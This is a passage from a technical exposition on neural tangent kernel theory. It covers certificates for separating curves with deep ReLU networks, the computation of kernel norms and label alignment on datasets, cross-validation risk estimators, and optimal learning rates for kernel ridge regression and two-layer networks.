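**Inverting the convolution.** The eigenfunctions of M are the sine and cosine waves along each curve, whatever the curve's shape in space. A wave with j cycles on a curve of length ℓ₁ has eigenvalue

2 ∫ k°(s) cos(2πjs/ℓ₁) ds, for s between 0 and r.

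Wang and colleagues keep only waves whose phase changes by at most 0.22 radians over a distance r. Their cosine is at least 0.95 over that distance, so every eigenvalue is at least about 0.95 times the whole local integral, which is of order m log L. M is therefore easy to invert on the subspace S spanned by these slow waves. The target ζ̂ lies in S because it is constant on each curve.

**Bounding the rest.** Let R be the difference between the full operator and M. R consists of a small error from straightening the curve and the contributions of all points farther than r from x along the curve. The table compares these contributions with the local one.

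| Points, relative to x | Contribution | Depth at which the local part dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Within r along the curve | at least about 0.54 · (3πm/4) ln L | – |
| Between r and 0.22/κ along the curve | at most about 0.46 · (3πm/4) ln L | follows from the choice of r |
| Farther along the curve and at a large angle | at most a constant times mℓκ | exp(C₁ℓκ) |
| Farther along the curve but at a small angle | at most a constant times mN ln(1 + 1/(κΔ)) | (1/(κΔ))^(C₂N) |

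The first two rows explain the exponent 0.46. If r were proportional to L^(−1/2), the two contributions would grow equally fast, so r has to shrink slightly more slowly. The last two rows do not grow with L, but the local part grows only as ln L, so it exceeds them only at a depth exponential in their size. This is why the required depth depends exponentially on curvature.

**Correcting the solution.** With these bounds, M⁻¹R (restricted to S) shrinks every function by a factor of at most 0.95. One first solves Mg₀ = ζ̂, which ignores R. This leaves an error Rg₀, and solving M for that error gives a correction, which leaves a smaller error, and so on. The result is the Neumann series

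g = g₀ − M⁻¹Rg₀ + (M⁻¹R)²g₀ − …

Each term is at most 0.95 times as large as the one before, so the norm of g is at most 20 times that of g₀.

So far, g solves the equation only after projection onto S. Applying the operator to g might also produce fast waves, which the projection removes. Wang and colleagues show that these waves are small by bounding the first three derivatives of the operator's output. A function with small derivatives can contain little of any fast wave, so almost nothing lies outside S. This step is why the construction needs the five continuous derivatives and the polynomial P.

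The proof restores the plateau by combining the near-solution for ζ̂ with a near-solution for the constant function 1, in proportions that cancel the plateau's effect. Repeating the construction on the remaining error reduces it to order 1/L. An uneven data density is easier to handle, since one can divide g by the density. The argument never requires an eigenfunction of T.

### Certificates computed numerically

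For specific curves, one can also solve the equation on a computer. Wang and colleagues placed 900 points on each of two curves on the ordinary sphere, computed k̂ between all pairs, and solved the resulting 1,800 linear equations for labels ±1. At depth 50, the certificate was largest near where the curves come closest. As they increased the depth, its largest values fell and the bumps caused by curvature smoothed out.

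A second experiment varied the number of near self-intersections, N. One class was a large circle and the other was a four-petalled clover whose petals nearly meet at a point on that circle. Reflecting petals outwards produced versions with N = 4, 3, 2 and 1 while keeping the length and maximum curvature nearly constant. The certificate's norm rose with N. Four related shapes are a small test, but they support the idea that repeated near-intersections make the problem harder even when length and curvature barely change.

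They also trained real networks with 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 10 layers. The data were 400 points from each of two curves in 128 dimensions, one a rotated copy of the other. They varied the angle of rotation from 0.2 to 1.0 radians. After 100,000 steps, the training error was low only if the kernel was narrow compared with the distance between the curves. According to the formula for k̂, k° falls to half its peak at an angle of 0.94 radians for two layers and 0.30 for ten, so the deeper networks could separate closer curves. Because the experiment fixed the training time and measured only training error, it is evidence that depth speeds up fitting at realistic widths, but it does not test accuracy on new data.

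### How far the theorem is from practice

With 100 layers, the theorem requires a width above 10¹⁹⁸ neurons per layer, before constants and logarithms, and 10²⁰ samples. Both figures are too low, because 100 layers are too few. The bound on the largest error, L^(−1/11), is 0.66 at L = 100 and does not fall to 1/2 until L = 2,048. The required depth also contains the 24th power of a logarithm that is at least ln d, which makes that power at least about 6 × 10¹⁹ for images of 28 × 28 pixels (d = 784).

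The constant C₁ is even worse. After the first two rows of the table are compared, only 1/480 of the local contribution is left to cover everything else. The proof sets C₁ to about 5,900 times another constant, which is near 1 by the formula for k°. Two circles that satisfy the 90-degree condition have ℓκ of at least 8.9, so the general formula requires more than 10^20,000 layers for them. For coaxial circles, the symmetric argument needs only a depth of order 1/Δ. The huge numbers come much more from slack in the general proof than from the difficulty of the task. Wang and colleagues call their rates "far from optimal", and Buchanan and colleagues attribute the excessive width to treating every change in the kernel during training as harmful.

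Some easy tasks also lack a small certificate. Suppose a plane separates the two curves, but each curve is long and winding. One would expect gradient descent to learn the classes quickly, yet Wang and colleagues note that the certificate can be large unless the network is deep. This is because a population certificate has to reproduce the values 1 and −1 along every bend, while a classifier needs only the right signs. They respond that the link between certificates and training speed is specific to the squared loss in the kernel regime. They cite Ji and Telgarsky, whose margin certificate for linearly separable data applies regardless of how much the curves wind.

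### Whether the depth is necessary

These results seem to conflict with Bietti and Bach's theorem that depth does not enlarge the RKHS of a fully connected ReLU network. Wang and colleagues respond that they proved only that a deep enough network is sufficient for efficient classification, and did not show that depth is necessary. When they wrote, it was not known whether some pairs of curves need a deep kernel to be classified efficiently.

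A two-layer network is enough to get a finite norm. The curves are disjoint and contain no opposite points, so some smooth even function on the sphere equals 1 on one curve and −1 on the other. By Bietti and Mairal's theorem, this function is in the two-layer network's RKHS even without biases. Its norm is therefore a fixed number, and the capacity bound applies. But the norm may be huge, and the theorem gives no formula for it in terms of the curves' shape. The deep construction gives such a formula, although with very poor constants.

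Adding layers without adding data eventually does harm. Wang and colleagues cite results showing that, in a certain infinite-depth limit, the ReLU kernel becomes a spike that is non-trivial only when the two inputs coincide. Training on one input then provides no specific information about nearby inputs. The theorem avoids this limit by requiring the number of samples to grow with the depth.

### Surfaces and images

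The method should carry over to regression on curves, because the construction works for any target whose derivatives along the curve are suitably bounded. However, Buchanan and colleagues point out that a bound on curvature may be unrealistic for images, because the sets traced out by moving or rotating objects in them are often not differentiable. Both groups propose studying convolutional networks, whose structure accounts for shifts of the image.

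Wang and colleagues also expect their argument to extend to surfaces and higher-dimensional sets, with requirements that grow at least exponentially with the dimension. Buchanan and colleagues had already proved that the random kernel is close to its deterministic formula in any dimension. However, the shape of k° suggests that the remaining step is harder than it looks. On a surface, the points at angle ν from x form a ring whose length is proportional to ν, which cancels the factor 1/ν in k°. Every ring then contributes about equally, and the share from a small neighbourhood of x does not grow with depth. A proof for surfaces would probably need a different way to control distant points, because it would lose the logarithmic factor by which nearby points outweigh distant ones on a curve.

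## Computing the norm and the label alignment of a dataset

We can compute yᵀK⁻¹y from the inputs and labels even when there is no formula for the target and no smooth curve to build on, as is the case for most datasets. We can also use K to compute the label alignment, which is how much of the label vector y lies along eigenvectors of K with large eigenvalues.

### The procedure

1. Scale every input to length 1, remove exact duplicates and shuffle the data.
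2. Fill in K from the kernel's formula, here the one for the two-layer ReLU network.
3. Compute the Cholesky factor of K, the lower-triangular matrix R with K = RRᵀ, and solve Rz = y. Then yᵀK⁻¹y = zᵀz.
4. Plot the running total z₁² + … + zᵢ² against i.
5. Compute the eigenvectors vᵢ of K and its eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ … ≥ μₙ, and plot the energies (vᵢᵀy)². For labels ±1 they add up to n.

The top-left i × i block of R is the Cholesky factor for the first i samples, so the running total in step 4 after i terms is the squared norm for those samples. One factorisation therefore gives the norm at every sample size. The same factorisation also gives prediction errors on unseen samples, because Rᵢᵢzᵢ is the error that the interpolant of the first i − 1 samples makes on sample i.

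If the running total levels off, the leading term of the generalisation bound, √(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n), falls as 1/√n. If the total grows as nᵃ, the leading term changes as n^((a−1)/2), so more data improves the bound only when a is below 1. A plateau suggests but does not prove that the target has a finite norm, because a larger sample may contain harder inputs.

The factorisation takes about n³/3 arithmetic operations, and K takes 8n² bytes in double precision. For n = 10,000 this means 3 × 10¹¹ operations and 800 MB, which a laptop can manage. For n = 100,000 it means 1,000 times as many operations and 80 GB. Computing all the eigenvectors takes several times as many operations as the factorisation, though still on the order of n³.

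### An example with four eigenvalues

Suppose four training inputs give a kernel matrix K with eigenvalues 1.8, 0.18, 0.018 and 0.0018. Labels of ±1 have a total energy of 4, and yᵀK⁻¹y is the sum of the label energy along each eigenvector divided by its eigenvalue. The table compares three ways to distribute the energy among the eigenvectors. The third column is computed with 0.01 added to every diagonal entry of K. The last column gives the number of gradient descent steps, with step size 0.5, needed to remove 99% of the squared training error in the linear approximation.

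| Energies | yᵀK⁻¹y | With 0.01 on the diagonal | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6, 0.36, 0.036, 0.004 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 19 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 617 | 126 | 1,788 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 2,222 | 339 | 2,558 |

In the first row, each direction contributes about 2 to the total, even though the last one holds only 0.1% of the energy. Moving another 1% of the energy from the first direction to the last would raise yᵀK⁻¹y from 8.2 to 30. The norm is very sensitive to small amounts of energy in directions where K has small eigenvalues.

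The leading term of the bound is 2.0 in the first row, 17.6 in the second and 33 in the third. For labels ±1, yᵀK⁻¹y is at least 2 because no eigenvalue of K exceeds n/2. The leading term is therefore at least 2/√n, which is 1 for four samples.

### Near-duplicates and the diagonal

Two nearly identical inputs give the kernel matrix a tiny eigenvalue. This does little harm if their labels agree, because the label vector then has almost no component along the corresponding eigenvector. If the labels disagree, the earlier calculation for a sharp step applies, and a single pair 0.1 degrees apart makes yᵀK⁻¹y at least about 7,200. With 10,000 samples the leading term is then at least 1.2, so one mislabelled near-duplicate can make the bound useless.

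Theorems that keep the smallest eigenvalue of K away from zero need well-spread inputs. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, prove such a bound for deep networks with smooth activations when the number of weights between the last two hidden layers exceeds n by a logarithmic factor. They assume inputs drawn independently from distributions such as a high-dimensional Gaussian, which almost never produce near-duplicates, but real image collections may contain them. If K is computed from the gradients of a finite network, it will also be singular for any data when the network has fewer than n parameters.

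A common remedy for numerical trouble is to add a small constant τ to the diagonal of K, but this changes the quantity being measured:

yᵀ(K + τI)⁻¹y = min over f of ‖f‖² + (1/τ) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

The function f no longer has to fit the labels exactly, so the result is never larger than yᵀK⁻¹y. In the table, τ = 0.01 barely changes the contributions of the two large eigenvalues but reduces that of the smallest by 85%. The result is also at most n/τ for any ±1 labels. If τ grows with the sample as nλ, as it does in kernel ridge regression with a fixed penalty λ, this bound is 1/λ. The curve may then level off even for random labels, so the plateau gives no information about the target's norm. It is safer to keep τ fixed and well below the eigenvalues that matter, and to repeat the calculation with a smaller τ.

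### True and random labels on images

Arora and colleagues made these measurements in 2019 on the first two classes of MNIST and CIFAR, with 10,000 training and 2,000 validation images from each dataset. They scaled the images to unit length and labelled the classes 1 and −1. They also trained a two-layer ReLU network with 10,000 neurons by full-batch gradient descent, with a step size of 0.001 and initial weights of scale 0.01, until the training loss converged.

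On both datasets the eigenvalues of K fell quickly. The true labels had most of their energy along the top eigenvectors, while the energy of random labels was spread almost evenly across the eigenvectors. Training was faster on the true labels than on the random ones, as the linear approximation predicts. Training was extremely slow on a third set of labels, which the researchers built from the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

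They then replaced a growing share of the training and validation labels with random ones. The leading term rose with that share, nearly matching the trend of the test error. They show its values only in a plot and do not discuss whether the bound is below 1.

The bound cannot be informative for most of the range of random-label shares. If a share ρ of the labels is random, the expected value of yᵀK⁻¹y is at least (1 − (1 − ρ)²) tr K⁻¹, and tr K⁻¹ is at least 2n. The mean square of the leading term is therefore at least 4(1 − (1 − ρ)²), which passes 1 when about 13% of the labels are random. If the eigenvalues of K fall quickly, tr K⁻¹ is much larger than 2n and the mean square passes 1 at a smaller share. The theorem on training speed also needs a width of order n⁷, or 10²⁸ neurons here, far more than the network had. The experiment is good evidence that the norm ranks different labellings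 of the same images correctly, but it does not establish a useful numerical guarantee.

### Information and nuisance directions

The sensitivity to small eigenvalues suggests treating them separately. In *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*, Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019) do this using the Jacobian, the matrix of the network's gradients at the training inputs. Its squared singular values are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. Directions with singular values above a chosen cutoff α form the information space, and the rest form the nuisance space.

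Their bound on the test error has two main parts. The first is 2‖y_N‖/√n, where y_N is the part of the labels in the nuisance space, which training leaves mostly unfitted. The second is proportional to

(√(Σ (vᵢᵀy)²/μᵢ) + Γ‖y_N‖/α)/√n,

where the sum runs only over information directions and Γ sets the length of training. The number of steps is about Γ/(ηα²), so training stops before it fits the nuisance directions.

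In the four-eigenvalue example, a cutoff between the second and third eigenvalues lowers the sum from 8.2 to 4 for the first set of labels and from 617 to 6.1 for the second. The two sets now differ mainly in the unfitted part, which holds 1% of the energy for the first set and half for the second. The split also works with near-duplicate inputs. If the inputs collapse onto a few cluster centres, the smallest eigenvalue falls to zero, but labels that agree within each cluster still lie entirely in the information space.

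Oymak and colleagues measured the split on a ResNet20, a standard convolutional network with about 270,000 parameters. They trained it with squared loss on 9,999 CIFAR-10 images of cars, planes and birds. The network has three outputs, so the label vector has about 30,000 entries. They took the top 50 directions as the information space. The table gives the share of label energy in that space, which is the square of the ratio they report.

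| Labels | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True | 52% | 97% |
| Half replaced by a wrong class | 34% | 56% |

The first column overstates the alignment. Each label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so with three equal classes a third of the labels' energy lies in their average, which carries no information about any image. If the information space contains that average, as it probably does, only about 19 of the 52 percentage points and about 1 of the 34 come from real alignment. Labels of ±1 with balanced classes avoid this problem.

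The rise in alignment during training shows the kernel adapting to the labels, which a frozen kernel cannot do. But alignment also rose for the corrupted labels, so high alignment between a trained kernel and its own training labels partly reflects memorisation. A forecast should use the kernel from before training, or labels the network has not seen.

### Comparing kernels for one target

One can also hold the target fixed and vary the kernel. Nitanda and Suzuki did this in the experiment described earlier, where targets suited the input layer, the output layer or both. They estimated the norm ‖G‖ from the source condition, for exponents s from 1/2 to 1. Since μᵢ/n approximates the i-th eigenvalue of T and (vᵢᵀy)²/n approximates the target's squared coefficient, the sample version is

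‖G‖² ≈ Σᵢ ((vᵢᵀy)²/n) · (n/μᵢ)²ˢ.

This equals yᵀK⁻¹y at s = 1/2 and n·yᵀK⁻²y at s = 1. The second quantity estimates the squared norm of an exact population certificate.

The experiments used eigenfunctions estimated from 10,000 inputs and a ReLU network with 20,000 neurons. Networks with a smooth version of the ReLU were then trained ten times for each choice of which layers to train. The good result for training both layers is partly guaranteed, because adding a second kernel can never raise the norm at s = 1/2. The targets came from the kernels' own eigenfunctions, so the differences between layers were probably larger than they would be on ordinary data.

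### Predicting the test error directly

The norm enters an upper bound, and it need not track the error itself. An older approach estimates the error. For kernel ridge regression with penalty λ, the generalised cross-validation estimate, which Craven and Wahba introduced in 1978, is

(mean-square training error) / ((1/n) Σᵢ λ/(λ + μᵢ/n))².

Each term λ/(λ + μᵢ/n) is the fraction of the labels' component along vᵢ that the method leaves unfitted. A more flexible fit has a smaller average fraction, so the formula multiplies its training error by a larger factor.

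As λ goes to 0, the estimate becomes n·yᵀK⁻²y/(tr K⁻¹)². This formula follows from leave-one-out errors. The interpolant of all the other samples misses label i by (K⁻¹y)ᵢ/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, and replacing each (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ by the average of the diagonal gives the formula. The numerator is the estimated squared norm of a population certificate, and tr K⁻¹ is the expected value of yᵀK⁻¹y for random labels. The estimate thus compares the actual labels with random ones under the same kernel, and multiplying the kernel by a constant does not change it. In the four-eigenvalue example it gives 0.014, 3.3 and 13 for the three sets of labels, whereas always predicting zero has an error of 1. Four samples are too few for an accurate estimate, but it is already low for the first set, which is easy, while the norm bound is still above 1.

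Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, arrived at the same formula from random matrix theory. They define a threshold ϑ by

ϑ = λ + (ϑ/n) · tr T(T + ϑ)⁻¹,

where the trace is the degrees of freedom, the number of directions that a kernel method with penalty ϑ actually fits. On average, the trained predictor captures a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + ϑ) of the target's component along the i-th eigenfunction of T. For labels without noise, this gives a formula for the learning curve:

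test error ≈ (dϑ/dλ) · Σᵢ cᵢ² (ϑ/(λᵢ + ϑ))².

The norm weights the same cᵢ² by 1/λᵢ, so a component with a tiny eigenvalue can dominate the norm while adding little to the test error. The learning-curve formula requires the eigenvalues of T and the target's coefficients. But Jacot and colleagues show that the test error is also about (ϑ/λ)² times the training error, and one can estimate ϑ from K.

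The estimator closely followed the measured test error on 2,000 MNIST images of the digits 7 and 9 and on 1,000 samples from the Higgs particle-physics dataset, with three standard kernels. In a smaller test with 200 digits, it found the best kernel width and penalty, as did fourfold cross-validation, which has to refit the predictor for every setting. The likelihood criterion often used with Gaussian processes led to penalties that were too large.

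Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, compared generalised cross-validation with the norm. They computed tangent kernels from the gradients of residual networks, most of them pretrained on ImageNet, and ran kernel ridge regression on five image datasets. The table gives each predictor's correlation with test error across sample sizes and penalties. The norm-based predictor is ‖f̂‖/√n, and the spectral one uses only the eigenvalues and two fitted constants.

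| Dataset and network | Cross-validation formula | Eigenvalues only | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 (random weights) | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

The norm's correlation with test error has the wrong sign on every dataset. Part of the reason could be that a very large penalty lowers the norm while making predictions worse. But on Fashion-MNIST, ‖f̂‖/√n grew with the sample size even without a penalty, while the test error fell. This does not contradict Arora and colleagues, who compared different labels at one sample size. Wei and colleagues kept the labels and changed the amount of data, and the norm failed to predict test error in that comparison.

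They also estimated how the terms cᵢ²/λᵢ of the target's squared norm change with i. If the terms behave as i^(−δ), their sum is finite only when δ is above 1. The estimates of δ ranged from −0.47 to −0.09, so the terms grew with i. Over the range of these experiments, the targets behave as if their norm were infinite, and no certificate with a fixed B describes them.

Alignment still explains much of how fast the test error falls. With eigenvalue-decay exponent b, alignment exponent δ and the best penalty, the theory predicts that the error falls as n^(−(b−1+δ)). On CIFAR-10, pretraining lowered b from 1.54 to 1.27, which on its own would slow learning, but it raised δ from −0.47 to −0.09. The predicted exponent rose from 0.07 to 0.18, close to the measured values of 0.06 and 0.16.

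These predictors give only estimates. The proofs assume that the kernel's features behave like those in standard random matrix models, and their error terms grow as λ shrinks. *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2022) shows a case with low-dimensional data where, at a fixed sample size, the estimator of Jacot and colleagues works for large penalties but fails for small ones. For such data, held-out samples are a safer check.

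In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) predict the learning curve without computing K. They use only the covariance matrix of the inputs and a decomposition of the target into polynomials to approximate the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of rotation-invariant kernels, a class that includes the NTKs of fully connected networks. The approximate eigenfunctions resemble Hermite polynomials, the standard orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian data. They prove the approximation for Gaussian inputs and find that images from CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet are often close enough to Gaussian for the predicted learning curves to hold. They also find that fully connected networks outside the kernel regime learn these polynomials in the predicted order.

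## Faster learning rates from eigenvalue decay and target smoothness

When some function of norm B fits every label exactly, the test error can fall as B²/n. Real labels usually contain noise, which slows this rate. Suppose each label is yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + noise, where f* is the target and the noise terms are independent with mean zero and variance σ². If we know only that f* has RKHS norm at most B, the bound on the squared error ‖f̂ − f*‖² falls as n^(−1/2). (In this section ‖·‖ is the root mean square over the data distribution, and ‖·‖_H is the RKHS norm.) The bound improves if we also know how fast the eigenvalues of T fall and how smooth the target is relative to the kernel.

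### Bias, variance and degrees of freedom

With unlimited data, kernel ridge regression with penalty λ keeps a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ) of the target's component along the eigenfunction φᵢ and loses the remaining λ/(λᵢ + λ). Assume the source condition f* = TˢG with s between 1/2 and 1, and let gᵢ be the coefficients of G. The lost part of component i is then λλᵢˢgᵢ/(λᵢ + λ). By the weighted inequality of arithmetic and geometric means,

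λᵢˢλ^(1−s) ≤ sλᵢ + (1 − s)λ ≤ λᵢ + λ,

so the lost part is at most λˢ|gᵢ|. Squaring and adding up gives

squared bias ≤ λ²ˢ‖G‖².

Noise adds a variance. From n samples one can estimate each coefficient of the target with a noise variance of about σ²/n, and the penalty then multiplies the estimate by λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ). This fraction is below 1, so its square is smaller still, and

variance ≤ (σ²/n) Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ) = (σ²/n) tr T(T + λ)⁻¹.

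The trace is the degrees of freedom, and it roughly counts the eigenvalues above λ, because an eigenvalue far above λ adds almost 1 to it and one far below λ adds almost nothing. Lowering the penalty reduces the bias but fits noise along more directions.

Suppose first that we know only the norm, so s = 1/2 and ‖G‖ = B. Each term λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ) is at most λᵢ/λ, and the eigenvalues of the two-layer ReLU kernel add up to 1/2, so there are at most 1/(2λ) degrees of freedom. The squared error is therefore at most λB² + σ²/(2λn). The penalty λ = σ/(B√(2n)) minimises this bound and gives √2·Bσ/√n, which is the n^(−1/2) rate. This rate covers the worst case, in which the eigenvalues fall so slowly that the degrees of freedom grow almost as fast as 1/λ.

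If the eigenvalues fall as i^(−b), only about λ^(−1/b) of them exceed λ. Replacing the sum by an integral makes this precise. If λᵢ ≤ Ai^(−b), then

tr T(T + λ)⁻¹ ≤ (π/b)/sin(π/b) · (A/λ)^(1/b).

The constant comes from *Fixing an error in Caponnetto and de Vito (2007)* (Sutherland, 2017), which corrects the paper that made this argument standard. For b = 2, A = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, the sum is 15.2. The corrected bound gives 15.7, whereas the original gives 6.3, which is below the sum. The error did not affect the power of λ, so the rate is unchanged.

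Ignoring constants, the squared error is now λ²ˢ + λ^(−1/b)/n. The two parts are equal when

λ = n^(−b/(2sb+1)),

and the squared error is then of order

n^(−2sb/(2sb+1)).

The exponent is above 1/2 whenever b > 1 and s ≥ 1/2, and it approaches 1 as b or s grows. The periodic parabola from earlier sections is between the cases s = 1/2 (a sample certificate) and s = 1 (an exact population certificate). Its coefficients and the kernel's eigenvalues both decay as 1/j², so it satisfies the source condition for every s below 3/4, and the error in learning it falls at nearly the rate n^(−3/4).

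### What the rate means for the ReLU kernel

For inputs spread evenly over the sphere in d dimensions, the earlier calculation with spherical harmonics gave b = d/(d − 1). The table shows the resulting rates and their values at n = 10⁶, ignoring constants.

| d | b | Rate at s = 1/2 | Rate at s = 1 | Value at s = 1/2 | Value at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | n^(−0.67) | n^(−0.80) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
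| 3 | 1.5 | n^(−0.60) | n^(−0.75) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 1.11 | n^(−0.53) | n^(−0.69) | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 1.01 | n^(−0.50) | n^(−0.67) | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

At this sample size, a norm bound by itself gives a squared error of 10⁻³. In ten dimensions, eigenvalue decay alone lowers that by less than a third, while a population certificate lowers it by a factor of about 14. Most of the gain in high dimensions therefore has to come from the target's smoothness. The number of directions the method fits, which is n times the squared error, likewise falls from about 700 for s = 1/2 to 73 for s = 1.

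The best penalty depends on s, which is rarely known. Li and colleagues review results that give the exact order of the error, not just an upper bound, for any penalty of the form λ = n^(−θ). When θ < b, the error is of order n^(−2sθ) + n^(−(1−θ/b)), provided that s is the largest exponent for which the source condition holds and that the eigenfunctions satisfy a boundedness condition. This formula shows how much the error grows when λ is chosen for the wrong s. In ten dimensions, with n = 10⁶, using the penalty for s = 1/2 on a target with s = 1 raises the error from 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 7 × 10⁻⁴, and the reverse mistake raises it from 7 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.0085. Since either mistake increases the error about tenfold, it is worth choosing λ with held-out data or generalised cross-validation.

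The rate for kernel ridge regression stops improving once s exceeds 1, an effect known as saturation. Ridge regression loses a fraction λ/(λ₁ + λ) of even the leading component, so its squared bias is of order λ² however smooth the target is, and its rate stays at n^(−2b/(2b+1)). Gradient descent does not saturate, because its error along each eigenfunction shrinks geometrically. For a target with s = 2 in ten dimensions, early-stopped gradient descent can reach a rate of n^(−0.82), while ridge regression can reach only n^(−0.69).

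### From the heuristic to a theorem

The derivation treats the eigenfunctions as exactly orthogonal on the sample. *Optimal Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm* (Caponnetto and De Vito, 2007) removes this assumption by comparing T with its sample version. The proof requires n to be at least a constant times the degrees of freedom divided by λ. Under this condition, the error from random inputs adds only terms that vanish faster than the bias and the variance. For s above 1/2, kernel ridge regression reaches the rate above with high probability. At s = 1/2 the condition on n narrowly fails, because it requires λ to be at least of order n^(−b/(b+1)), which is the order of the best penalty. The paper therefore uses a slightly larger penalty, which increases the error by a power of log n.

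The theorem establishes how the error scales, but its constants are so large that one still has to measure the error at realistic sample sizes. After Sutherland's correction, the bound includes a factor of 96 ln²(6/p), or about 2,200 for a failure probability of p = 0.05. In ten dimensions with n = 10⁶ and s = 1/2, this factor alone raises the bound from 7 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.5. At s = 1, the sample-size condition requires at least about 5 × 10⁹ samples, even if we take the degrees of freedom to be exactly λ^(−1/b).

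### Nitanda and Suzuki's theorem for networks

Nitanda and Suzuki carried the rate over from kernel methods to a two-layer network. Their algorithm trains both layers and the biases. Each step draws a new example (x, y) and follows the gradient of

½(f(x; W) − y)² + (λ/2)‖W − W₀‖²,

where W stands for all the parameters and ‖W − W₀‖ is their ordinary distance from initialisation. Besides correcting the prediction, each step thus pulls every parameter back towards its initial value by a fraction ηλ. After n steps, and so n examples, the algorithm returns the average of all the parameter values it has passed through. In the linear approximation, distance from initialisation corresponds to the RKHS norm, so the penalty does the work of λ in kernel ridge regression. Averaging removes much of the noise that a constant step size would otherwise leave in the final weights.

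The theorem makes four assumptions.

- The activation is smooth, with a bounded second derivative, a first derivative of at most 2 in absolute value and at most linear growth. This admits the sigmoid, tanh and smooth versions of the ReLU, but not the ReLU itself.
- Inputs have length at most 1, and labels lie between −1 and 1.
- The target is TˢG with s between 1/2 and 1, where T belongs to the infinite-width kernel for both layers.
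- The eigenvalues of T fall as i^(−b) with b > 1. An upper bound of this form is enough for the rate, and the matching lower bound serves only to show that the rate is optimal.

The step size η must satisfy 4(6 + λ)η ≤ 1, so a constant just below 1/24 works when λ is small. Then for any ε > 0, if the network is wide enough, with high probability over its initial weights its expected squared error is at most ε plus a universal constant times the sum of the other terms in this table.

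| Term | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| ε | The network has finite width. |
| λ²ˢ‖G‖² | The penalty holds the weights near their initial values (bias). |
| ‖f*‖²_H/(n + 1) + ‖f*‖²_H/(λη²(n + 1)²) | Training starts from the zero function and takes only n steps. |
| (1 + ‖f*‖² + ‖G‖²) · tr T(T + λ)⁻¹/(n + 1) | Each gradient uses a single random example (variance). |

With λ = n^(−b/(2sb+1)), the error from starting at zero is of order 1/n, which is smaller than the bias and the variance. The latter two still balance, so the squared error is of order n^(−2sb/(2sb+1)), apart from ε. For inputs spread evenly over the sphere, a corollary gives n^(−2sd/(2sd+d−1)), the formula used for the table of rates. The corollary's network uses a smooth approximation of the ReLU, such as swish, while the source condition refers to the kernel of the ReLU itself.

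The variance term contains a 1 where the heuristic has σ², so it does not vanish for noise-free labels, and the theorem never gives the B²/n rate that is possible when a function of norm B fits every label. Nitanda and Suzuki bound the squared error, whereas Arora and colleagues bound a 1-Lipschitz loss, such as the absolute error, for labels that the kernel fits with a bounded norm. The new rate is therefore not directly comparable with the older n^(−1/2), although Nitanda and Suzuki present it as an improvement. A squared error of n^(−0.53) guarantees only an absolute error of n^(−0.26), so for noise-free labels and s = 1/2 the older bound is stronger. The advantage of the new theorem is that it allows noisy labels and gives faster rates for smoother targets.

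It also needs no positive lower bound on the least eigenvalue of K, which earlier proofs used to keep the weights near initialisation. Nitanda and Suzuki instead fix the number of steps and make the network wide enough to stay close to its kernel for that many steps. They run the network and the kernel method on the same examples and show that the averaged predictions differ by at most ε at every input in the support of the distribution. A bound that held with high probability at each input separately would not be enough, because the squared error averages over all inputs at once. The proof must then pass from the random kernel of a finite network to its infinite-width limit, which takes some care because the target may lie outside the finite network's RKHS.

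The width in this proof grows exponentially with n. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) and *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extend optimal rates to deep networks.

### What "optimal" means

Caponnetto and De Vito also proved a matching lower bound. For any method, some distribution that satisfies the assumptions makes the squared error at least of order n^(−2sb/(2sb+1)). The proof constructs about exp(δ^(−1/(2sb))) targets in the class whose pairwise squared distances are of order δ. The labels are random, and their probabilities depend only slightly on the target, so each sample provides information of order at most δ for telling two targets apart. Identifying the right target requires information of about the logarithm of the number of targets, which is δ^(−1/(2sb)). Hence nδ must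 reach δ^(−1/(2sb)), and solving for δ gives the rate.

In this setting, no method can improve on Nitanda and Suzuki's worst-case rate over the whole class by more than a constant factor. Their conclusion that no method outperforms theirs is true in this sense, but it leaves room for improvement in several ways.

Caponnetto and De Vito point out that the worst distribution may change with n, whereas in practice one collects more data from a single distribution. They show that for any b′ > b and any method, some fixed distribution gives an expected error at least of order n^(−2sb′/(2sb′+1)) for infinitely many sample sizes. Since b′ can be arbitrarily close to b, the rate for a fixed distribution can be only slightly faster than the worst-case rate.

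Power-law decay is also an idealisation. *Kernel regression, minimax rates and effective dimensionality* (2016) argues that there is no strong reason to expect it for complex data, whose eigenvalues may plateau or switch between rates of decay. The ReLU kernel has plateaus because all harmonics of the same degree share an eigenvalue. In ten dimensions there are 935 harmonics of degree 4 or less, so a method that fits about 700 directions, as in the example with n = 10⁶ and s = 1/2, uses only about five distinct eigenvalues, too few for a power law to describe well.

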